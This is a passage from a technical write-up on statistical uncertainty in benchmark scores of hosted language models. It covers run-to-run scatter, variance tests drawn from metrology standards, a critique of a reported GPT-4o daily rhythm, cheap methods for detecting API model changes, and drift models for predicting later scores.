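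The likely cause is that servers batch requests to save time, and the mix of requests in a batch can affect how the computer rounds intermediate results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these small numerical differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but have a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer answers contain more tokens at which they can diverge, and Atil and colleagues found that they were less stable. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its answers were identical every time.

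Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated the same prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero in May and June 2025. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, and 9% for a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. In 30 runs, that would be about seven and three different answers, respectively. The study counted differently worded answers as distinct even if they meant the same thing, so its figures can't be converted into an error bar for accuracy. They show that a local control's answers may also vary between runs if it runs on software built for speed.

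Scatter in accuracy can also be small. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did the same task three times, and its success rate was close to 96% each time. Scatter depends on the model and the task, so testers should measure it on their own test.

This variation belongs in e, the sampling noise, although Nicholson calls it "baseline behavioural drift". Two runs a minute apart can differ as much as two runs a month apart, even though the expected score μ stays the same. Averaging runs reduces this noise but not the effect of later updates. In the GPT-4o example, the average of ten runs has a standard uncertainty of about 0.010, compared with 0.033 for a single run. A tester who also counts the noise as drift will make the interval too wide.

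The distinction is less clear if server conditions shift many answers in the same direction during a session. Repeats within a session would then agree more closely than repeats across sessions, and the extra variation would be between-session variance. Atil and colleagues ran two of their least stable combinations 20 times and found that the scores did not follow the bell curve that averages of 100 independent answers roughly should. This hints at shared shifts, but 20 runs are too few to confirm them.

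### Differences that may only be scatter

The same reasoning weakens the Gemini 3 Flash result. Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy at low effort with far fewer requests than the 400 used in the earlier illustration:

| Date in 2026 | Requests at low effort | Accuracy | u, with each request as one trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October | 38 | 0.71 | 0.074 |
| 10 November | 28 | 0.80 | 0.076 |
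| 11 November | 36 | 0.87 | 0.056 |
| 26 November | 50 | 0.85 | 0.050 |

If the true accuracy had been 0.81 throughout, the typical standard uncertainty of a score would have been 0.065. The range of four equally noisy scores averages about 2.06 times their standard uncertainty, so chance alone would produce a range of about 0.13, compared with the observed 0.16. Chance would produce scores at least this uneven about 28% of the time.

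That calculation treats each request as a single right-or-wrong trial, but each request contained three problems. If success on each problem was independent of the others, the noise would be smaller by a factor of √3. The typical range from chance would then be 0.08, and scores this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The actual noise is probably between these two estimates. The audits also stopped once high effort had beaten low effort often enough, so bad luck at low effort tended to end an audit early and leave a low score on record. The evidence for a real change of 0.16 is weak, although a smaller change is quite possible.

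The other two models that Zhang and colleagues tested on those dates showed even less evidence of change. Low-effort accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.68 to 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Luna. By the same calculation, chance alone would give average ranges of 0.12 and 0.14, both wider than the observed ranges.

GardenBench has a similar problem. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran its roughly 100 pass-or-fail tests daily on most of their models from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores fluctuated enough from day to day to reorder the models, which they took as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. But they didn't compare the fluctuations with sampling noise. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%. By the binomial formula, the difference between two such scores has a standard uncertainty of about 6 percentage points. Even if the true figure were half that because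 the questions are fixed, the weaker model would come out ahead by chance on more than a third of days. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they couldn't process images, so they took only the four text-based suites, which have about 35 tests in total.

An earlier trial run of GardenBench shows how easily a tester can link a fluctuation in scores to an announced model change. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score on 26 July and scored slightly lower the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have caused the drop, but a score is likely to fall after a record high anyway, and the announcement came two days after the drop.

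Individual answers can change even when the total score does not. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified the same 12 mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart, with a known model update in between. It got seven right both times, but three tasks went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The paper treats this as invisible drift. Ordinary scatter could also have caused these changes, given that 44 of GPT-4o's 100 answers switched within ten runs. Only repeated runs on each date could have separated the two explanations.

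### No visible change

*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the date mattered. The researchers had GPT-4.1 run a complete particle-physics analysis, searching simulated collision data for signs of a new particle, on five days that included a weekend. They submitted 16 runs per configuration, all in August and September 2025. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API, but the average results stayed roughly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the researchers considered normal.

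This is encouraging for treating a model as unchanged for a few days, but only a large change would have shown up. If the true failure rate were 20% every day, the difference between the failure rates measured on two days, with 16 runs each, would have a standard uncertainty (u) of 14 percentage points. The failure rate would therefore have to move by nearly 30 percentage points to reach 2u.

### Observed sizes and shapes

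These cases aren't a random sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a dramatic change than an uneventful year, and providers can only report faults that someone noticed. The large steps therefore probably overstate what a tester should expect in a typical month, and small lasting changes are probably missing from the record. The table is most useful for choosing the shape of a drift model and a plausible upper limit on the drift.

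| Observation | Size | Time scale | Shape | Role of sampling noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, band-gap error | Up to 43% from the mean | One day | Step | Can't explain it |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned GPT and GPT-3.5, band-gap error | Up to 9%, 13% and 19% from the mean | 18 months | Unclear | Depends on the number of compounds |
| GPT-4, prime numbers, March to June 2023 | −33 points | One version change | Step, perhaps in answering habits | Can't explain it |
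| Open-weight models, successive versions | 8 points on average, in either direction | One version change | Step | About 2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, routing fault | 16% of requests at worst; −5 points in the worked example | 30 days | Temporary, growing towards the end | Would hide the effect in most sessions |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Score effect unknown | About 3 days | Temporary step | Unknown |
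| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | Range of 16 points | 33 days | Unclear | Typical range of 8–13 points by chance |
| GardenBench, 16 models | Daily changes in ranking | 15 days | Scatter, no trend | Could explain much of it |
| Five models at temperature zero | Range of 5–15 points on some tasks | Repeated runs | Scatter | Probably the whole effect |
| GPT-4.1, particle physics | No visible change | Five days | Flat | Would hide all but large changes |

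## Testing whether sessions differ by more than chance

A tester who has run the same test several times can check for drift by comparing the variance of the session scores with the variance expected from sampling noise alone. If neither the hosted model nor the test has changed, the two should be about equal. If the scores vary clearly more than expected, something else changed between sessions. The between-session variance, τ², is the variance this adds to the scores.

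### The variance test

Suppose a tester runs S sessions and gets the scores s₁, s₂, …, s_S, with mean s̄. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the sampling noise u of a session's score from repeats within sessions, for example by asking every question twice.
2. Calculate the variance of the session scores, v = Σ(sⱼ − s̄)² / (S − 1).
3. Divide to get F = v / u². If nothing changes between sessions, F should be close to 1.
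4. Subtract to get an estimate of the between-session variance, τ² = v − u².

The subtraction works because each score is the session's expected score plus sampling noise. The two vary independently, so their variances add, and v estimates τ² + u².

For example, six monthly sessions on 400 fixed items, with u = 0.015, might give scores of 0.74, 0.76, 0.71, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.74. The mean is 0.73 and v is 0.00048. Since u² is 0.000225, F is 2.13 and the estimate of τ is √0.000255 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

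To test whether 2.13 is unusually high, the tester multiplies it by S − 1 and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution expected from sampling noise alone. Here 5 × 2.13 = 10.7. Chance produces a value above 11.1 only 5% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.06), even though the estimated τ is slightly larger than the sampling noise.

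The chi-square version treats u as known. If u is estimated from limited data, the tester compares F with an F-distribution instead, which allows for error in both variances. If the sessions differ in size, the tester replaces u² with the average of their u² values.

The result depends heavily on using the right u. The binomial formula, which also counts differences in item difficulty, gives u = 0.022 for these sessions. F would then be 0.97 and the estimate of τ² slightly negative. Analyse-it's *Variance components* describes the usual practice of setting such an estimate to zero, because a variance can't be negative. The tester would conclude there was no sign of drift, although the correct u gives a borderline result.

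The test can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the judge, so regrading or a local control should come first. It also gives the same F for the six scores in any order, including a steady fall from 0.76 to 0.70, which calls for a different drift model than random scatter does. A plot of the scores against time is therefore also necessary.

### The GUM's voltage example

Annex H.5 of the GUM works through the same test for a Zener voltage standard, an electronic device that supplies a steady voltage of about 10 V. A laboratory measures it five times a day on ten days within two weeks. The ten daily means range from 10.000013 V to 10.000172 V, with a standard deviation of 57 microvolts (µV).

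Measurements on the same day have a standard deviation of 85 µV. The mean of five should therefore have a standard deviation of 85/√5 = 38 µV, well below the observed 57. The ratio of the variances is

F = 57² / 38² = 2.25.

The numerator has 9 degrees of freedom (ten days minus one) and the denominator 40 (four for each day). With these degrees of freedom, F would exceed 2.12 by chance 5% of the time and 2.45 by chance 2.5% of the time. The day-to-day effect is therefore significant at the 5% level but not at the 2.5% level. Subtracting the variances gives a between-day standard deviation of 43 µV.

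The laboratory's error bar depends on whether it accepts the effect. If it does, it treats the ten daily means as its data, and the overall mean has a standard uncertainty of 57/√10 = 18 µV with 9 degrees of freedom. If it rejects the effect, it pools all 50 measurements and gets a standard uncertainty of 13 µV with 49 degrees of freedom. After allowing for the degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is ±41 µV in the first case and ±26 µV in the second.

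The GUM calls it prudent to accept the effect, because rejecting it could understate the uncertainty. The 18 µV figure is a valid estimate whether or not the days really differ, while the 13 µV figure is valid only if they don't. The same approach seems right for hosted models. A tester can average the session scores and divide their standard deviation by √S without deciding whether the sessions differ significantly.

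The GUM adds that a laboratory should investigate the cause of an apparent day-to-day effect if it can, because the method handles only random effects. A single update in the middle of a series is not a random effect. *Measurement uncertainty for metrological applications*, a technical specification from ISO, extends the approach to three levels: repeatability, day-to-day effects and long-term effects. For a hosted model, an evaluator would run sessions on several consecutive days and repeat this every month or two, which would show whether the scores move mostly from day to day or over longer periods.

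### A reported daily and weekly rhythm in GPT-4o

The most intensive series of sessions on one snapshot is in Tschisgale and Wulff's *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026). They asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, gives four statements about connecting batteries and bulbs, one of them correct. Each statement classified correctly earned a quarter point. Over 6,930 answers, the mean score was 0.632 and the standard deviation was 0.260.

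Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant trend. The fitted line moved by about 1.5 points over the whole period, with a standard error of about the same size. They then looked for cycles using Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves and measures the power of each. Six frequencies stood out, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculated that these explain 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together swing the score by about 14 points from lowest to highest. They suggest that providers may serve lower-quality answers when demand is high.

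The paper does not report a variance test, but its figures allow one, and the test finds almost no variation between sessions beyond what chance would produce. If results do depend on the time of day, the definition of the measurand should include it.

The powers of the six waves add up to 0.001392. If that is 20.3% of the variance of the session averages, that variance is about 0.00686. Sampling noise alone would give a variance of 0.260²/10 = 0.00676. The ratio of the first variance to the second is about 1.02, and with 693 sessions its standard error is √(2/692) = 0.054. Chance would produce a ratio at least this high almost 40% of the time.

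The 20.3% is also hard to reconcile with the noise. If cycles accounted for that much of the variance, only 0.0055 would remain for everything else. But averages of ten answers should have a sampling variance of about 0.0066, even with the supposed cycles subtracted from the scatter of individual answers.

To set a threshold, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times, which destroys any cycle, and recorded the power at each frequency. They counted a frequency as significant if its real power exceeded 95% of the shuffled values. This is a sound test for one frequency chosen in advance, but they applied it separately to about 88. Pure noise would put four or five frequencies above the threshold on average. If the frequencies were independent, noise would produce at least six, the number they found, about 28% of the time.

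The share of variance explained is misleading for a similar reason. For pure noise with this variance, the threshold in the same analysis is roughly 0.00021, and the six observed powers range from 0.00021 to 0.00027. Six frequencies that only just passed would together account for about 18% of the variance. Allowing for all 88 frequencies would raise the threshold to roughly 0.00035, which is higher than any of the six powers.

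The periods don't fit the proposed explanation especially well either. There is no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm whose shape varies over the week would instead produce peaks on either side, at 28.0 and 21.0 hours. There is an observed peak at exactly 21.0 hours, but the 28.0-hour prediction is about three hours from the observed peak at 30.9. They attribute the 9.6-hour peak to a 12-hour rhythm that also varies over the week, and give its expected periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct periods are 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so the 9.6-hour peak remains unexplained.

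There are some caveats to this reanalysis:

- Rounding in the published 0.260 could move the ratio by about 0.004 in either direction.
- A technical fault left nine time points without data, and the researchers filled them with the overall mean. If the published variance includes them, it is about 1% too low and the ratio should be 1.03.
- Neighbouring frequencies are correlated in this type of analysis, so the 28% is only approximate. The 7.3-day and 5.5-day peaks are neighbours and may well be one fluctuation counted twice.

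None of these changes the conclusion much. The raw data are public, so anyone could check this by calculating the variance within each group of ten answers and running the test directly.

### What a non-significant test leaves possible

The GPT-4o result doesn't show that the expected score stayed constant. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the variance ratio is about 1.015 + 1.645 × 0.054 = 1.10. The between-session variance could therefore be as large as 0.10 × 0.00676 = 0.0007, which makes τ about 0.026, or 2.6 points. Correcting for the missing time points, and for any between-session variance already included in the 0.260, raises this limit to about 3 points. A sine wave with τ = 2.6 points would move the score by about 7 points from top to bottom, so a real daily rhythm about half as large as the reported one is still possible.

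This was also only one question. If the model's success rates on different questions rise and fall at different times, these changes would partly cancel in the average over a test with many questions. A shared cause, such as lower numerical precision, could instead shift the success rates on many questions together.

Most testers have far fewer than 693 sessions, so they can rule out only larger values of τ. In the example with six monthly sessions, the upper 95% limit for τ is 4.3 points, nearly three times the sampling noise. If the true τ were equal to the sampling noise, six sessions would give a significant result only about 35% of the time, and 30 sessions about 85%. A tester with six sessions and p = 0.06 would be wrong to set τ to zero. The estimate of 1.6 points is better, and a distribution that covers everything from zero to more than 4 points is better still.

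Testing too often raises the risk of false alarms. A tester who checks 20 unrelated scores at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one. The risk also grows, though more slowly, when a tester repeats a test after every new session. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard remedy, which is to calculate a running statistic after each observation and raise an alarm the first time it passes a threshold b. The tester chooses b to limit false alarms over the whole period of monitoring. A higher b means fewer false alarms but later detection.

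Testers who look for changes in individual questions need a similar correction, because a test may have hundreds of questions. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports how results on each question change when customers move from one commercial model version to another. The researchers asked every question 50 times per version and controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the questions they flag. They also required each change to be large enough to matter in practice, and used random permutations to check how many questions they would flag from noise alone. Even with 50 repeats, if a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two versions has a standard uncertainty of 10 points, compared with 22 points for the ten repeats used in an earlier study of small open-weight models.

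### Dividing a budget among sessions

If the measurand is the average score over a period, between-session variance also affects how a tester should spend a fixed number of answers. With S sessions of n answers each, the variance of the average is

u² = τ²/S + σ²/(Sn),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single answer around its question's own success rate. The second term depends only on the total number of answers, Sn. The first shrinks only when the tester adds sessions.

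Take a budget of 2,000 answers and σ = 40 points, which is typical of a test on which the model gets about 80% of questions right. For τ, the table uses the limit of 2.6 points from the GPT-4o data and half that value, 1.3 points:

| Sessions | Answers per session | u if τ = 1.3 points | u if τ = 2.6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 500 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
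| 8 | 250 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The binomial formula, or any other formula that counts only sampling noise, would give 0.9 points in every row. For a single session with τ = 1.3, that is little more than half the true uncertainty, and the underestimate could not be detected from that session's data alone.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few sessions. If each session has a fixed cost, such as an hour of staff pay, the best number of answers per session is (σ/τ) × √(fixed cost of a session / cost of an answer). When τ is 1.3 points, this is about 97 answers if starting a session costs as much as 10 answers, and about 310 if it costs as much as 100.

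The formula assumes that the shifts in different sessions are independent. Eight sessions in one afternoon would probably share the same server conditions and give little more information than one session. The tester should spread sessions over the whole period and vary the hour and the day of the week. If there is a weekly cycle, running every session on Monday at nine would give them all the same error, which the variance test can't detect.

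The sessions should also reuse the same questions, such as one set of 250 in all eight sessions, so that differences in difficulty don't look like drift.

If the measurand is the score on one particular date, it is best to collect all the answers on or near that date. A tester who then wants to predict a later score still needs an estimate of τ, which one large session can't provide.

### Tests on outputs instead of scores

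Scores are an inefficient way to detect that a model has changed, because marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it. Several newer methods compare the outputs directly. They are much cheaper and more sensitive, but they measure changes in the outputs rather than in the score.

The first uses log probabilities. Before a model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x" many times, requests one token of output each time, and averages the log probability of each candidate token, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. The tester does this in two periods and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. A permutation test, which repeatedly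 shuffles the responses between the two periods, shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

The researchers tested log-probability tracking on five open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and repeated runs of a 100-question algebra test scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra test.

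In the field, the researchers monitored endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. Finding no changes in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. These rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers set a very strict alarm threshold of 12 standard deviations. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

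One of the OpenAI endpoints was the same GPT-4o snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff tested, and it showed no change between June and December 2025. This is good evidence against a lasting change to the weights during their study. It doesn't rule out a daily rhythm, because the method compared one 24-hour window with the next, and such a rhythm would look much the same in both.

The main limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the output text. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time. But for some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences on the server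 determine which one the model produces. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then produces the same one of the two tokens every time.

They show mathematically why this works. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of a small change falls to zero for an ordinary prompt but grows without limit for a border input.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose first token varies. They then sample each border input 50 times as a reference and a few more times at every later check. A single border input with three samples per check is not enough, because two equally likely tokens will give the same result in all three samples 25% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five prompts and averaged the differences. With 15 one-token requests per check, the method reached an AUC of 0.9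 for about $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that also needs only output text reached 0.61 at that price, and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints monitored daily for 23 days, or 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Most were cheap endpoints for open-weight models, so the rate may not apply to the large developers' own APIs. In one case, which the provider had announced, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a completely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, in January 2026. Software that relied on the old name would have kept running without an error.

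Border inputs are harder to use with reasoning models. The method needs the first token the model produces, and an API that hides the reasoning also hides that token, so the method failed on two endpoints. In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78%, but for a few of these they had to pay for reasoning tokens with every request.

The third method compares longer samples of text. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in total, and converts each response into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the text). These vectors form a fingerprint. For each prompt, the system compares two fingerprints using the energy distance,

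E = 2 × (average distance between the two groups) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second).

If both sets of responses come from the same distribution, E is zero apart from sampling noise. The system adds E over the prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test. Because it repeats the test every few hours with a new fingerprint, it converts the p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 when nothing has changed. An e-value of 20 or more therefore occurs by chance at most 5% of the time, and there are valid ways to combine e-values while deciding after each one whether to stop.

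Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a model they ran themselves. The system detected four of them at the next fingerprint, including a move to lower numerical precision and a switch of serving software. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect the fifth, a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, they monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several providers. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra did. A month later, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

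The DeepInfra result may have arisen because requests went to machines with different settings. The provider probably wasn't updating the model every few hours. If so, the differences are between-session variance, which a tester can account for by running more sessions.

None of these methods measures how far a score has moved. A single step of fine-tuning or Parasail's change of hardware may have no measurable effect on accuracy. The methods can also miss changes that do matter. A provider could lower a model's scores by making it stop reasoning sooner, without affecting its first token. Temporary faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. At the peak of the Sonnet 4 routing fault, when 16% of requests went wrong, only two or three of the 15 daily border-input samples would have been affected.

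Daily checks are mainly useful for dating a change. In the earlier example of a score that fell from 0.78 to 0.71 in September, not knowing the day of the update added 0.020 to the standard uncertainty of the monthly average. A daily check that found the day would cut this to less than 0.001. The tester would still need a session before the change and another after it to measure its size. With 400 fixed items and u = 0.015 per session, the 95% interval for the step is about ±4 points, so a tester can be certain that a model changed without knowing whether its score rose or fell.

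## Writing drift and updates as functions of time

To estimate a hosted model's expected score on a later date, a tester needs a drift model, which is a formula with uncertain parameters for the expected score as a function of time. A variance test or a daily check can only show that the model has changed. The choice of formula determines how fast the error bar grows with the horizon h, the time between the last session and the date the estimate is for. The earlier estimate for 1 November used the simplest drift model, in which the change has an estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty of 5 points, whatever the horizon.

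### The fixed allowance

Calibration laboratories routinely use allowances like this. EA (2022), the association of European accreditation bodies, gives the example of a laboratory that calibrates a 10 kg weight against a reference weight. The reference may have changed since its last calibration, so the formula for the unknown mass includes a drift term. Based on past calibrations, the laboratory estimates this term as zero, within ±15 mg. When only the limits ±a are known, EA prescribes a rectangular distribution, which makes every value between them equally likely and has a standard uncertainty of a/√3, or 8.7 mg here. Including the drift term raises the combined uncertainty only slightly, from 27.9 mg to 29.2 mg.

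In two other examples from the same guide, the laboratory adapts the allowance to what it knows. A reference resistor's resistance has risen in the past, so the laboratory corrects its value by +20 mΩ and allows ±10 mΩ for the remaining drift. For a gauge block, experience suggests that zero drift is most likely, so the laboratory uses a triangular distribution, which peaks in the middle and has a standard uncertainty of a/√6.

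A tester could likewise assume that a hosted model's expected score will stay within 5 points of its current value. The standard uncertainty for drift is then 5/√3 = 2.9 points. Combining this with sampling noise of 1.5 points from one session gives 3.3 points, so most of the error bar comes from the assumed limits.

Those limits are hard to justify. Coquet (2019), in *La dérive dans l'évaluation de l'incertitude*, criticises the common practice of dividing the difference between calibration points by 2√3, because it treats the largest change seen so far as the largest possible. A tester who set limits from six sessions with little drift would make the same mistake. JCGM 101 partly addresses this with a distribution for uncertain limits. If the limits could be anywhere from ±2 to ±8 points instead of exactly ±5, the standard uncertainty rises only from 2.9 to 3.1, but the 95% interval widens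 from ±4.8 to ±5.9.

The allowance's other weakness is that it is the same for tomorrow as for next year. This does little harm in a laboratory that recalibrates regularly, since the allowance only has to cover one interval. But a published model score may stay in use for a long time. *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), a guide from the British accreditation body UKAS, notes that a reliable history may make it possible to predict an instrument's error at a given later time, which requires a formula that includes time.

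### Correcting a known shift

If the tester knows the size of a shift, they should correct for it. Clause 10.3.5 of GUM-6 deprecates leaving out a correction of known value and enlarging the uncertainty instead, which it calls "scientifically unsound".

The earlier regrading example shows why. The new judge graded 4 points lower than the old one, and the tester wants December's score of 66 on the old judge's scale. If the shift also applies to the December answers, the corrected score is 70. The session contributes a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points and the judge shift contributes 1.4, so the 95% interval is about 66 to 74. A tester who leaves the score at 66 and adds the 4 points to the error bar gets 66 ± 8, or 58 to 74. That interval is twice as wide, and the tester has good evidence against every value in its lower half.

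The size and direction of most drift after the last session, however, are unknown. NIST's statistics handbook recommends reporting the measurement as taken, with an adjusted uncertainty, when a bias is too poorly understood to correct. Similarly, *Additive or multiplicative corrections*, a worked example about pressure measurement, describes widening the uncertainty as poor but common practice for a known bias, and as more justified when the laboratory knows only a range for the bias. A drift term with a mean of zero is therefore legitimate, provided the tester has first corrected for everything they could measure.

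There is one situation in which a tester may knowingly apply the wrong correction on most days. Annex F of the GUM, in the current text by JCGM (2008), considers a correction b(t) that varies over a range of t when calculating it separately for every value would cost too much. The simple solution is to apply the average correction over the whole range,

b̄ = ∫ b(t) dt / (t₂ − t₁), integrated from t₁ to t₂,

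and to add the average of (b(t) − b̄)² to the variance.

A leaderboard that publishes one score per model for each quarter could do this. Suppose sessions show that a model's expected score fell steadily by 3 points over the quarter. The average correction to the opening score is −1.5 points, and the spread around it adds 3/√12 = 0.87 points of standard uncertainty. If the standard uncertainty is 1.5 points for the score itself and 1.0 for the measured correction, and the two are independent, the total is √(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.87²) = 2.0 points. Averaging alone still makes the published score wrong by 1.5 points on the first and last days. The GUM therefore requires a clear statement of what the uncertainty represents. If the measurand is the quarterly average itself, the total excludes the 0.87 points, because the result isn't applied to a single day.

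### A straight line through a long record

Clause 10.6 of GUM-6 has a drift model that predicts the future well. The model is for a 200 Ω resistance standard that a national laboratory recalibrates roughly every six months. Over 20 calibrations in 5,471 days (15 years), the resistance's deviation from 200 Ω rose from 17.91 to 18.69 parts per million (ppm). Each calibration has a standard uncertainty of 0.025 ppm.

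The laboratory fits a straight line by least squares. The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.023 ppm, close to the 0.025 ppm expected from the calibrations alone, so there is no sign that the drift departs from a straight line. A customer brings in a resistor on day 9,242, about six months after the last calibration. Extrapolating the line to that day gives 18.6917 ppm with a standard uncertainty of 0.0123 ppm.

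That uncertainty comes from the formula

u² = s² ( 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ),

where s is the standard uncertainty of one calibration, n is the number of calibrations, tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. The first term is the uncertainty in the height of the line at the middle of the record. The second comes from the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the middle. Here the terms are 0.050 and 0.192, so u = 0.025 × √0.242 = 0.0123. The 95% interval is ±0.0258 ppm, or 2.10u, where 2.10 is the value from the t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom (20 points minus one each for the slope and the height).

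The prediction is twice as precise as any single calibration, even though it lies outside the record. This is because the line extends only 183 days beyond 15 years of data, or 3% of the record, and because the resistance moved by about 30 times the uncertainty of a calibration, which makes the slope clear. The laboratory also has reason to expect a linear drift, because the drift has recognised physical causes and many other high-quality resistors have behaved this way.

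A few weeks of model scores have none of these advantages. If the six scores from the variance test (74, 76, 71, 73, 70 and 74) came from weekly sessions, the fitted line would fall by 0.46 points a week. The scores scatter around it by 2.3 points, more than the sampling noise of 1.5, so the tester should use 2.3 for s. The slope then has a standard uncertainty of 0.54 points a week, which is larger than the slope.

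Four weeks after the last session, the line predicts a score of 70.0 with a standard uncertainty of 3.6 points. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is ±10 points. The prediction reaches beyond the record by 80% of the record's length. To extrapolate as cautiously as the resistance laboratory, the tester could predict only about a day past the last session.

The interval is also valid only if the expected score follows a straight line over time. The score changes when someone changes the system, not because the weights age as a resistor does. Changes recorded so far are mostly steps and scatter, so a line should not be the default.

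### Scatter that does not grow

If conditions differ from session to session but leave no lasting effect, the expected score on a given day is a long-run mean m plus an independent deviation with variance τ². GUM-6 uses the same structure for batches of reference material, where each jar differs slightly from the batch average. A mixture of server settings behind one model name could produce this variation in scores.

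The best estimate is then the average of all S sessions, however long ago they took place. For the expected score on one later day, the variance is

u² = τ² + (τ² + σₑ²)/S,

where σₑ is the sampling noise of one session. The first term is that day's own deviation, and the second is the uncertainty of the long-run mean. With the six scores, τ = 1.6 and σₑ = 1.5, so u = 1.8 points. If the measurand is the long-run mean itself, only the second term remains and u is 0.9. Neither figure depends on h.

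A cycle is another source of bounded variation. Suppose the expected score follows a sine wave with an amplitude of A points around its mean, perhaps because of server load, and the tester doesn't know where in the cycle the date of use falls. JCGM 101 assigns equal probability to every phase. The expected score then has an arc-sine distribution, which is U-shaped because a sine wave changes slowly near its peaks and troughs and quickly in between. Its standard deviation is A/√2, which is 2.1 points at every horizon if A is 3 points.

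The usual 1.96u would give an interval of ±4.2 points, but the cycle cannot move the score by more than 3 points. A tester who knows the phase should correct the score for the cycle.

### Changes that persist

The simplest model of lasting changes is a random walk, in which the expected score takes a small independent step each week and has no tendency to return to its earlier level. The variances of the steps add, so after h weeks the change has variance q²h, where q is the standard deviation of one week's change. If q is 1 point, the standard uncertainty from drift is 1 point after one week, 2 points after four weeks and 3.6 points after 13 weeks. A random walk suits a provider that frequently makes small lasting changes. Estimates of the current score should then give recent sessions most of the weight, because the expected score has drifted since the older ones.

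The tester can estimate q from the differences between neighbouring sessions' scores, which for weekly sessions have a variance of q² plus twice the sampling variance. The differences also help to distinguish a random walk from independent scatter. In a random walk, scores from neighbouring sessions tend to be closer together than scores from distant ones, so half the mean squared difference between neighbours should be clearly smaller than the overall variance of the scores. For the six scores, the differences are +2, −5, +2, −3 and +4. Half their mean square is 5.8, against an overall variance of 4.8. This shows no sign of a random walk, but six sessions are too few to rule one out.

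Autoregression covers the cases in between. Each deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new random part, so a bad week tends to be followed by another bad week but the effect fades. If the tester knows today's deviation d, the best estimate for h weeks ahead is m + φʰd, with variance

u² = τ²(1 − φ²ʰ).

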